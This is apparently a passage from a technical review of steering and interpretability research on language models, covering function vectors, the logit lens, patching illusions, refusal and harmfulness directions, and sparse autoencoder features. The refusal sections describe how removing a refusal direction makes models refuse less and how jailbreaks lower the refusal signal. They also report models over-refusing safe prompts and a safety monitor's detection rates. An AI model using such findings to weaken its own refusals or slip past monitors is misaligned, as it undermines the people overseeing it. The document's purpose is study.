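Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them to prompts that contained a question word and no examples. Across six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters. The main results don't include a comparison with random vectors, but a random vector would be unlikely to produce the right opposite for each word, just as it would be unlikely to produce the right list of legal moves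 in Othello.

The vectors can override the prompt. When GPT-J had to continue "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%. This is good evidence that the vector carries the task itself and not just an instruction to answer briefly. The labels given to other vectors are less certain. For example, the English–French vector came from translations of single words but sometimes made GPT-J continue the whole sentence in French, so it may represent "write in French" more than "translate this word".

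A vector could also work by making a set of likely answers more probable. Todd and colleagues tested this by converting the vectors into scores for each word in the vocabulary. The country–capital vector gave high scores to Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the antonym vector gave high scores to words such as "negate". They then built new vectors that matched the originals only on the 100 highest-scoring words. The new capitals vector reached 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the original. The new antonym vector reached only 4.8%, against 48.2%, so the original must contain something besides a list of high-scoring words. The same antonym vector works for every question, so it can't contain the answers either, and later layers have to combine it with the question word to produce an answer such as "dry".

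Some vectors can also be added together. Todd and colleagues combined three vectors for list tasks (copy the first item, copy the last item, and give the capital of the first item) to make one for giving the capital of the last item. With this vector, GPT-J scored 60%, compared with 32% when given ten examples. The same method failed for translating the last item into French, scoring 6%.

A later paper, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), selects heads without interventions, choosing those whose output on task prompts differs most from their expected output on ordinary text. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

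### Reading answers with the logit lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It takes the activation *h*, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies the result by the output matrix *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = LayerNorm(*h*) · *W*.

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual predictions. It has no trained parts, so it can't learn the task, as a powerful probe can. But it detects an answer only if the model stores it in the form that the output matrix uses.

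The single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared this lens with steering on 12 tasks, each with 60 to 95 questions and eight wordings, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). To compute a function vector, Nadaf averaged the residual stream over 15 prompts with five examples each and subtracted the average over the same 15 questions without examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the term "task vectors" for vectors taken from the residual stream, to distinguish them from sums of head outputs.

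Nadaf counted steering as successful if average accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens if, at some layer, the right token was in its top ten for more than 10% of questions. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. The pattern in the paper's title, steering that works where the lens fails, is therefore the exception. Nadaf also says that steering matched or beat the lens on every task, but the paper's detailed results include counterexamples, such as English–Spanish translation in the base Mistral, where the lens scored 1.000 and steering 0.92.

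The table shows the two most striking cases and one of the harder ones to explain. The last two columns come from a follow-up with trained probes.

| Task and model | Steering, best wording | Steering, mean of eight wordings | Logit lens | Trained probe | Same probe, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of a word, Llama Instruct | 0.960 | 0.777 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Capital of a country, Llama base | 0.880 | 0.665 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
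| Colour of an object, Gemma Instruct | 0.900 | 0.575 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |

The paper's main gaps are based on the best wording, and Nadaf also chose the layer and strength at which each vector scored best. The gaps are still large when measured against the averages.

### What "not decodable" means here

The lens figures come from prompts without examples or steering. On such prompts, the base Llama answered only 8% of the capital questions correctly, compared with 84% when it was given five examples. The lens at the last layer shows the model's own predictions, so a low score there mostly confirms that the unsteered model was unlikely to name the capital.

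A fairer comparison would apply the lens after steering. Nadaf did this too, and on the capital questions the score never rose above 0.078 at any later layer. This is hard to reconcile with the steering result, because if a steered model starts its answer with "Paris", then "Paris" must be the top token at the last layer. The two scores probably count different things. Under the steering score, the answer can appear anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score counts only the answer's first token in the next position. An answer that began with a line break or "the city of" would therefore be marked wrong under the lens score even though it was correct under the steering score.

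The scoring is even more lenient for first letters, because it only checks whether the output contains the letter. A model that repeated "apple" would get credit for "a". This may be why steering in Llama Instruct averaged 0.777, while the five-example prompts that the vectors came from scored only 0.38.

Trained probes weaken the claim further. Nadaf trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict the answer from unsteered activations, tested it on new questions, and compared it with the same network trained on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang recommend. Five of the ten cases previously classed as unreadable were readable by this test, including both of the paper's headline cases. The capital result is not very secure, because it is based on 18 countries and on layer 2, the best of 16 layers tried.

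Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three are object-colour tasks with only about eight possible answers. A probe can fit all of them into its top ten whatever the object is, so the test could not have detected the information. The fourth case is first letters in the base Llama, where the probe beat its control by only two points. The fifth is synonyms in Mistral Instruct, where the probe scored 0.049. But the same kind of probe scored 0.000 on past tenses in the base Mistral, where the lens scored 1.000. Training a probe on "walked" and "jumped" does not teach it to predict "baked", so its failure on tasks where nearly every question has its own answer is weak evidence about the activations.

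Another, more basic problem with the comparison is that the lens is used to look for the answer, which differs from question to question, while the vector carries something common to all the questions. Park and colleagues' inner product doesn't solve this problem, since it relates the reading and steering directions of a single concept. To show that a task can be controlled but not read, a researcher would have to train a probe to tell which task the model is about to perform and find that the probe fails.

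Nadaf infers that function vectors encode instructions for a computation, which is plausible for Todd and colleagues' vectors. But Nadaf's prompts already name the task, as in "The capital of France is", so a vector that encoded only "give the answer now" could explain many of the results. The vectors worked nearly as well on other wordings of the same task (0.632 against 0.665 for capitals in the base Llama), which is consistent with either explanation. Adding the capital vector to a question about a country's language would distinguish the two.

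In Mistral Instruct, steering raised the lens score for object colours from 0.012 to 0.918, but in Llama and Gemma it barely changed the score on the tasks where the lens had failed. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answers directly into Mistral's activations but redirect later processing in the other two model families. However, steering also hardly changed the lens score for capitals in Mistral Instruct, so the families did not differ on every task. If the steered models begin their answers differently, the scoring mismatch could also produce the contrast between families.

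### Success through a dormant path

Even when an intervention clearly works, it may not act on the variable that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (A) and copy one component's activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in" (B). If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the landmark's location. A subspace patch copies only the part along a unit vector *v*:

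new *b* = *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*,

where *a* and *b* are the component's activations in the two runs.

Suppose the component has two dimensions, with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0). The first dimension differs between the landmarks, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second dimension, and a value of 1 there would push the answer towards Paris, but it is 0 in both runs. The component therefore does not affect the model's answers, which depend on other components.

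The next patch is along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto *v* are 1/√2 for *a* and −1/√2 for *b*, so they differ by √2. Adding √2 · *v* = (1, 1) to *b* gives (0, 1), which moves the model's output towards Paris.

| What the patch copies from A | New activation in B | Push towards Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Both dimensions | (1, 0) | none |
| First dimension only | (1, 0) | none |
| Second dimension only | (−1, 0) | none |
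| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | yes |

The landmarks differ along the diagonal because of the first dimension, and patching along it changes the model's output because of the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch activates a dormant path and makes it look as if the model stored the location along the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the model should continue with "Mary". An automated search for effective directions found one in an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) that seemed to encode the positions of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because many directions in their internal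 activity have no effect on their output. The same search elsewhere in the model found a direction for the same information, and further experiments confirmed it.

Wu and colleagues (2024), who use this kind of search in their own work, replied that the definition is too broad because it also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

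In the small example, let *u* = (1, −1)/√2 be the other diagonal. The second dimension equals (*v*·*x* − *u*·*x*)/√2, so another valid description is that both diagonals carry the location and their effects normally cancel, but patching *v* alone stops them from cancelling. The two descriptions give identical predictions for every patch. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the second description but find it implausible in general, because it would imply that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of directions whose effects cancel exactly. The remaining disagreement is over which description counts as an explanation of the model, and the patching results alone can't settle it. A practical check is to patch the whole component as well, since an effect that appears only when part of it is patched suggests a dormant path.

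Nadaf cites the illusion as a precedent for steering that works outside readable directions. But the illusion is mainly a risk for directions found by searching for an effect. In the example, the difference between *a* and *b* is (2, 0), which has no component along the dormant dimension, and adding it does nothing. A mean difference could still activate an unusual path if the researcher amplifies it or adds it in a very different context. Nadaf used strengths of up to five times the measured difference.

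The same problem affects attempts to edit facts. Earlier researchers had used patching to locate a fact in particular layers and then changed it with a rank-one edit, a small change to a layer's weights that alters its response to one input direction. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where patching locates a fact does not predict where an edit works best, and that edits could succeed even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism by showing that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, so an edit can also work by opening a dormant path. A successful edit to a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

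### Sufficient and necessary directions

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. In *Steering the Language Axis*, another single-author preprint, Srivastav (2026) tested both properties for the choice of output language in two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

To find the language axis, Srivastav took 20,000 pairs of translated sentences for each pair of languages and calculated the main directions along which the activations varied. The axis at each layer is the one of these directions that best separated the two languages. Unlike in the invented French example, subject matter could not explain the separation, because the sentences were translations of each other.

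Adding the English-to-Chinese axis at layer 18 of Qwen raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from zero to 99.4%. Random vectors of the same length raised it only to 2.7%, so the axis is sufficient to make the model reply in Chinese characters. The added vector was five times as long as the average distance between the languages, but three times was enough at layer 17. A separate axis for English and Spanish also worked, which shows that steering can change the language without changing the script. It doesn't show that the Chinese axis represents language rather than script, because the two axes are different vectors.

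Srivastav then removed the axis from one layer at a time, by setting its value to the average over both languages, while the model answered Chinese prompts. Without any intervention, 89.0% of the characters were Chinese. Removing the axis at early or middle layers didn't change this figure, but removing it at the last layer lowered the figure to 17.6%. In Llama, removal at the last layer lowered the figure from 93.4% to 26%. The abstract's claim that the model falls back to English once the signal is gone is true only of the last layer. Srivastav is more cautious in the discussion, writing that removing a single axis doesn't fully suppress a language, particularly Spanish.

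Chinese output thus does not require the axis in the early and middle layers. The model may store the language along several directions, or later layers may restore it from the prompt, which is still in Chinese. Removing the axis at every layer at once would help to distinguish these explanations. The effect at the last layer suggests that the axis is largely necessary there, but that layer is also fragile, and steering it often made the models repeat themselves. The language axis is one of the directions along which activations vary most, so a good control would remove another direction with similar variation rather than a random one.

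Todd and colleagues' main experiments also test sufficiency, because they add or restore the outputs of the chosen heads. To test whether those heads are necessary, a researcher could give the model ordinary prompts with good examples and replace the ten heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated tasks. If GPT-J still gave the right opposites, it would have another way to learn the task from its examples.

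## Harmfulness and refusal: two meanings for one direction

Srivastav's translated sentence pairs kept subject matter constant, but research on refusal usually starts from data in which harmfulness and refusal vary together. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either the harm in the request or the refusal the model is about to write.

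In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found that this one direction separated the two groups. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse less. The direction is therefore readable and controllable, and most researchers call it the refusal direction. But these results could be explained equally well if the direction represents the harmfulness of the request instead of the decision to refuse. If it represents harm, adding it while a model processes a request for a bread recipe should make the model treat the recipe as dangerous and refuse.

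### Separate signals at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the two signals at different places in the prompt. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to show that the reply comes next. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template in three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B).

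At each of the two tokens, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then turned to the model's mistakes, where harm and refusal come apart. Llama 3, for example, refused the harmless question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They gave each of these requests a score:

*s* = cos(activation, average for refused harmful) − cos(activation, average for answered harmless).

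A positive score means that the activation is more like those of refused harmful requests. The average scores had opposite signs at the two tokens:

| Request | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | positive | negative |
| Harmless, but refused | negative | positive |

Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

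The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain words such as "kill" and "strangle". Their activations at the end of the request still scored as harmless, which is evidence against the idea that those activations track violent vocabulary. However, the pool of harmless requests that the models answered included other XSTest questions, so a shared style may have contributed to the score.

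*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a version of XSTest that matches harmful and harmless prompts on surface features. A probe on those features alone had an AUROC of 0.54, while a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B reached 1.00. Harm was also readable in five base models with a different architecture, Mamba, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. Base models have not been trained as assistants, so these probes are unlikely to depend on learned refusal.

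### A question that reverses the answer

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. Both are mean differences between largely the same two groups of requests, so the data alone don't justify the different names. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering doesn't justify the names either. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

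To separate the two meanings, they added a question to the end of each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No".

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer to the question about harm from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Llama 3 gave similar results with a different wording of the question. The same harmfulness vector made a model refuse plain requests and answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. A vector that only made certain opening words more likely could not easily do both.

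The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" was already the right answer for a harmless request, and a vector with no effect would also have left it unchanged. Pushing the other way along the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", the opposite of what a harm signal would do, so the direction did have some effect. But the test can't show whether it represents refusing or just saying no.

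Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question. They added the refusal direction to every token, because adding it only to the request had almost no effect. In a further experiment, they took mean differences from several token positions and added each one in the same place, before the question. The difference from the last token of the request was the most effective at producing "Certainly", so where it was added cannot explain why it worked best.

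Reversing the question would help resolve the remaining ambiguity. The first two columns of predictions below are for the experiments above, and the third is for a new test in which the model answers "Certainly" if the request is safe.

| What the added direction represents | Plain harmless request | "Could this cause harm?" | "Is this safe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | refusal | Certainly | No |
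| The model is about to refuse | refusal | No | No |
| A preference for "Certainly" | answer | Certainly | Certainly |

The researcher could separate refusing from saying no by asking the model to answer with the letter A or B. A direction that represents a negative answer should make the model favour whichever letter stands for "no", while a direction for refusal should make it decline to choose.

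### How general is "harmfulness"?

Zhao and colleagues also asked Qwen2 whether a request encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, and steering had similar effects. The result therefore depends less on one wording. But while the test distinguishes harm from refusal, it doesn't distinguish harm from related concepts, so the harmfulness direction might represent wrongdoing or a breach of the rules.

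There may also be several harmfulness directions. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions had an average cosine of 0.89. At the best layer, steering with the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence changed the model's judgement of every request of that kind. The direction for political campaigning changed only 32%, and a direction averaged over all categories changed 52%.

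A monitor built from the harmfulness score showed the same limits. It classified requests by comparing them with the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On texts OpenAI had collected for content moderation, the Qwen2 version detected 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to 83–95%. Many of these texts are hostile statements rather than requests, so the original score may have represented requests for help with something harmful more than harm in general.

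The Llama 2 version detected at least 80% of harmful inputs in nearly every category without extra examples, but it wrongly flagged 65% of the safe conversations in another collection.

At the end of the request, harmfulness is readable for requests like those in the training data and, in some models, strongly controllable. It is also partly identified, because the evidence favours harm over refusal or violent vocabulary as the direction's meaning. Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal helps explain some jailbreaks, in which the refusal score fell but the harmfulness score stayed high.

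If harmfulness and refusal are two signals, the harmfulness signal should influence the refusal signal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this on 42 pairs of matched requests in the open model OLMo-3 7B. The experiment copied part of the activation from one request in a pair to the other, starting with a single harm direction and widening to a three-dimensional subspace for moral content in general. Copying more of the subspace increased the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of the harm direction alone.

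Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal depends on harm and not on broader moral content. But about three quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace, so the harm direction accounts for only a minority of that input. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal did depend on broader moral content, and the sample for Qwen2.5 7B was too small to tell.

### Several refusal directions

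Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 refusal directions, each from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't. Some sets contained dangerous requests, while others contained requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated the model as a person.

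The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Whether that makes the directions similar depends on how many dimensions the activations vary along. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the token where a model commits to a reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In the three models with a reported baseline, the cosine between unrelated directions could reach 0.41 to 0.51 by chance. If the models in the refusal study are similar, many of the 11 directions are not much more alike than unrelated directions could be by chance.

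Joad and colleagues nevertheless found that the directions had similar effects. They chose 200 test prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Steering with random SAE features had a much weaker effect than steering with the features active during refusals.

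Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob, but their reported refusal rates are weak evidence for this, because they chose steering strengths that produced a high refusal rate, and rates close to 100% can hardly differ. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B was an exception, leaving the rates at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

The refusals also differed in content. The direction from requests that treated the model as a person produced replies about not being human, the direction from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and the directions from dangerous requests produced warnings about harm or the law. The directions look interchangeable only when researchers classify each reply only as refusal or compliance, because such a coarse measure can hide what a vector represents, as with function vectors.

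Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for refusal directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, with a penalty for side effects. On 128 harmless instructions, the resulting directions induced refusal more effectively than the mean difference. Wollschläger and colleagues also found cones of such directions. A cone contains every sum λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … in which the *b*'s are perpendicular and no λ is negative.

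A model can have a cone of refusal directions but only one refusal mechanism. Suppose refusal depends only on the sum of three coordinates, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃. A push of length 1 along any axis raises the sum by 1, and any combination of such pushes also raises it. The three perpendicular axes therefore span a cone in which every direction induces refusal, although the model uses only one number, the sum.

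Perpendicular directions can still interact, so Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction must also leave the others unaffected in later layers. They report several refusal directions that meet it, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cone is. But they found these directions by searching for an effect, so the directions may work through the dormant paths that Makelov and colleagues described.

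### Why a steering effect cannot fix a direction

The cone is an example of a more general problem. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) then have exactly the same effect, although the cosine between them is

1 / √(1² + 5²) = 0.20.

No steering experiment on this model could show which of the two vectors is the "real" one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. For a small push *αv* at some layer, the model's output scores change by approximately *αJv*, where the matrix *J* contains the derivative of each score with respect to each dimension of the activation. Suppose that *n* is a direction the later layers ignore, so that *Jn* = 0. Then

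*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*,

and *v* + *n* steers exactly as *v* does. The directions with *Jn* = 0 form the null space of *J*. If it contains even one direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*, and together they form its equivalence class.

The size of a real model's null space is less clear. A language model has many more output scores than activation dimensions, so *J* could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size from how activations vary over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 substantial directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, whatever the model does with the others. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can also have a large effect on the output, as with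 the dormant path. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of *J*.

### Do the experiments show equivalence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on both models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean difference *v* from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered with *v* and with *v* plus a random perpendicular vector, and scored the texts with separate classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's *d* (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average *d* was between 0.06 and 0.19.

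These random vectors had a length of 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of *v*. If *v* had a length of 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only 11°. The original and altered vectors would then steer the model in similar ways because they were nearly the same, even if the model had no null space.

An appendix repeats the comparison with random vectors of the same length as *v* and measures the change in the next-token scores. Adding the perpendicular vector produced a change 54% to 105% as large as the one steering with *v* had produced relative to the unsteered model. If the added vectors had been in the null space, the scores would not have changed.

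Venkatesh and Kurapath count the result as support because this change was only 47–73% as large as the difference between steering with *v* and steering with a random vector of the same length. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times that length, so the ratio would be 1/√2, or 71%, in a model equally sensitive to every direction. The five values for Qwen are between 67% and 73%.

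Another experiment compared *v* with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations for the same prompts varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but *d* stayed between about −0.25 and 0.25. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where *d* was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the two vectors in that case as nearly opposite but equivalent in effect.

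The minus sign matters little because a principal component's sign is arbitrary, and reversing the component would make the cosine +0.54. More importantly, two vectors will also look equivalent if neither has much effect. The paper includes the unsteered model only at the start of its steering-strength curves and in its comparison of next-token scores. It gives no value of *d* for steering versus no steering, so readers can't tell whether 0.19 is small compared with the effect of *v* on sentiment. Steering with the reversed component as well would be a simple check. If that also gave the same sentiment as *v*, the component probably had no effect on sentiment in either direction.

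Some results count against equivalence. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried different kinds of prompts, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to compute *v*. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores for these traits. But *d* is the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone should make it smaller.

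### What would narrow the candidates

Even without these experiments, the null-space argument shows that a steering effect alone can't identify a unique direction, though it leaves open whether other evidence could. In the example with two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically but give very different readings, because a projection onto (1, 5) mostly measures the second coordinate. A researcher who knows that the concept changes only the first coordinate can use the readings to rule out (1, 5).

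New prompts can also help distinguish directions. Zhao and colleagues' two directions both made the model refuse plain requests, but their effects differed when the question was appended. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue correctly that new prompts can't help if the later layers ignore the same directions on every prompt, but that condition didn't hold for these two directions.

Conversely, a single vector can come from different mixtures of concepts. If three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference vector of (1, 1) could reflect a change in the third concept alone or in the first two together. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues from this kind of ambiguity that the difference vector and the steering vector together don't determine whether steering will help or harm the intended behaviour.

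Researchers can reduce this ambiguity with an assumption or with better data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) assumes that only a few concepts change between the two texts in a pair. Under the paper's conditions, researchers can then recover a separate steering vector for each concept, although the vectors' lengths and order remain undetermined. Without this assumption, each learned vector may change every concept, and separating the concepts requires pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

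For refusal, the model's mistakes provide something close to such pairs. Suppose that harm adds a vector *H* to the activations at some token and an upcoming refusal adds *R*. The possible comparisons then give:

| Comparison of averages | Difference |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | *H* + *R* |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | *H* |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | *R* |
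| Refused harmful minus refused harmless | *H* |

The first comparison, which is the usual one, mixes *H* with *R*, while the last holds refusal constant. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Siu and colleagues (2025) in which a direction from this last kind of comparison, taken at the end of the template, could fail to induce refusal effectively. We would expect this if the usual direction at that token owes its effect mainly to *R*.

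The table applies only if the groups differ in no other way, which is rarely true when some of them consist of a model's mistakes. The harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, and in Zhao and colleagues' study most of the answered ones came from a different data set. Better pairs would match in subject and degree of harm, such as two wordings of the same harmless question, only one of which the model refuses.

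## Sparse autoencoder features: when the label does not match the effect

In the studies of harmfulness and refusal, researchers began with a concept, collected texts with and without it, and looked for a direction that separated them. Sparse autoencoders instead produce thousands of directions without labels, and researchers decide afterwards what each one means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The resulting label describes what a feature responds to. People often assume that it also describes what the model will do if they amplify the feature, and several studies have tested that assumption.

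### How researchers train and label an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature activities *z*, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation, *x̂*:

*z* = σ(*xE* + *b*),  *x̂* = *zD* + *c*.

The function σ sets small values to zero, and each row of *D* is the direction of one feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the usual training objective, which is to make

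‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and *λ* sets the price of each one. Without that price, the SAE could reconstruct activations well by using most of its features at once, and no single feature would need to correspond to anything in particular. Some SAEs have a fixed limit instead. Those that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained for *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describe activations of 768 numbers with a dictionary of 4,096 directions, of which 40 can be active at a time.

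The encoder determines when a feature is active, but researchers steer with the feature's decoder row. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that, in Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder weights are a filter and the decoder row is a pattern.

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person, or more often a language model, what the texts have in common. They can then score the label by giving it to another model, which uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the feature's actual activity. It measures only how well the label describes that activity, not how the feature affects the model's output.

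The best-known success is Golden Gate Claude. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at a high value, the model brought the bridge into replies on unrelated subjects. To hold a feature at a value *α*, they changed its entry in *z*, decoded the result and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

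*x* + (*α* − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is the feature's original activity and *d*ᵢ its decoder direction. Amplifying an SAE feature is therefore ordinary steering along that direction. In this case the label and the effect matched, but nothing in the training objective requires them to.

### Features that respond to a word and features that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature's input and output roles separately. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplified the feature strongly and measured how much more probable the highest-ranked token on the list became, reducing the score if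 its rank was low.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not visibly change the topic, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluently about hair.

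Arad and colleagues tested 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between mostly scored low on both. Only a few features scored high on both, and these often steered towards a neighbouring word; for example, one that favoured "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

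Part of this split comes from how the input score is defined. A feature that makes the model write "hair" has to be active just before the word, for instance on "her" in "she brushed her hair". The input score is based only on the token where the feature is most active, so it could be zero even if all of the feature's top texts were about hair. Someone who read the whole passages might still choose the right label. A feature for sarcasm would probably score low on both measures, because no short list of tokens captures sarcasm. The result therefore shows only that features seldom respond to the same tokens they produce, not that their labels are usually wrong.

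Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in each steered text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random selections of the same size brought no significant gain. However, some improvement was almost guaranteed because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens, so a fairer test would need a separate judge.

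### AxBench and its rebuttal

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with other ways of detecting concepts and steering models. It uses existing SAE feature labels as its concepts, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Methods that need training received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

The detection test includes difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense. Simple methods such as the mean difference did best, and SAE features were not competitive. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

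The table gives steering scores for Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows are from Arad and colleagues, who ran the benchmark again.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
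| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE features, second run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
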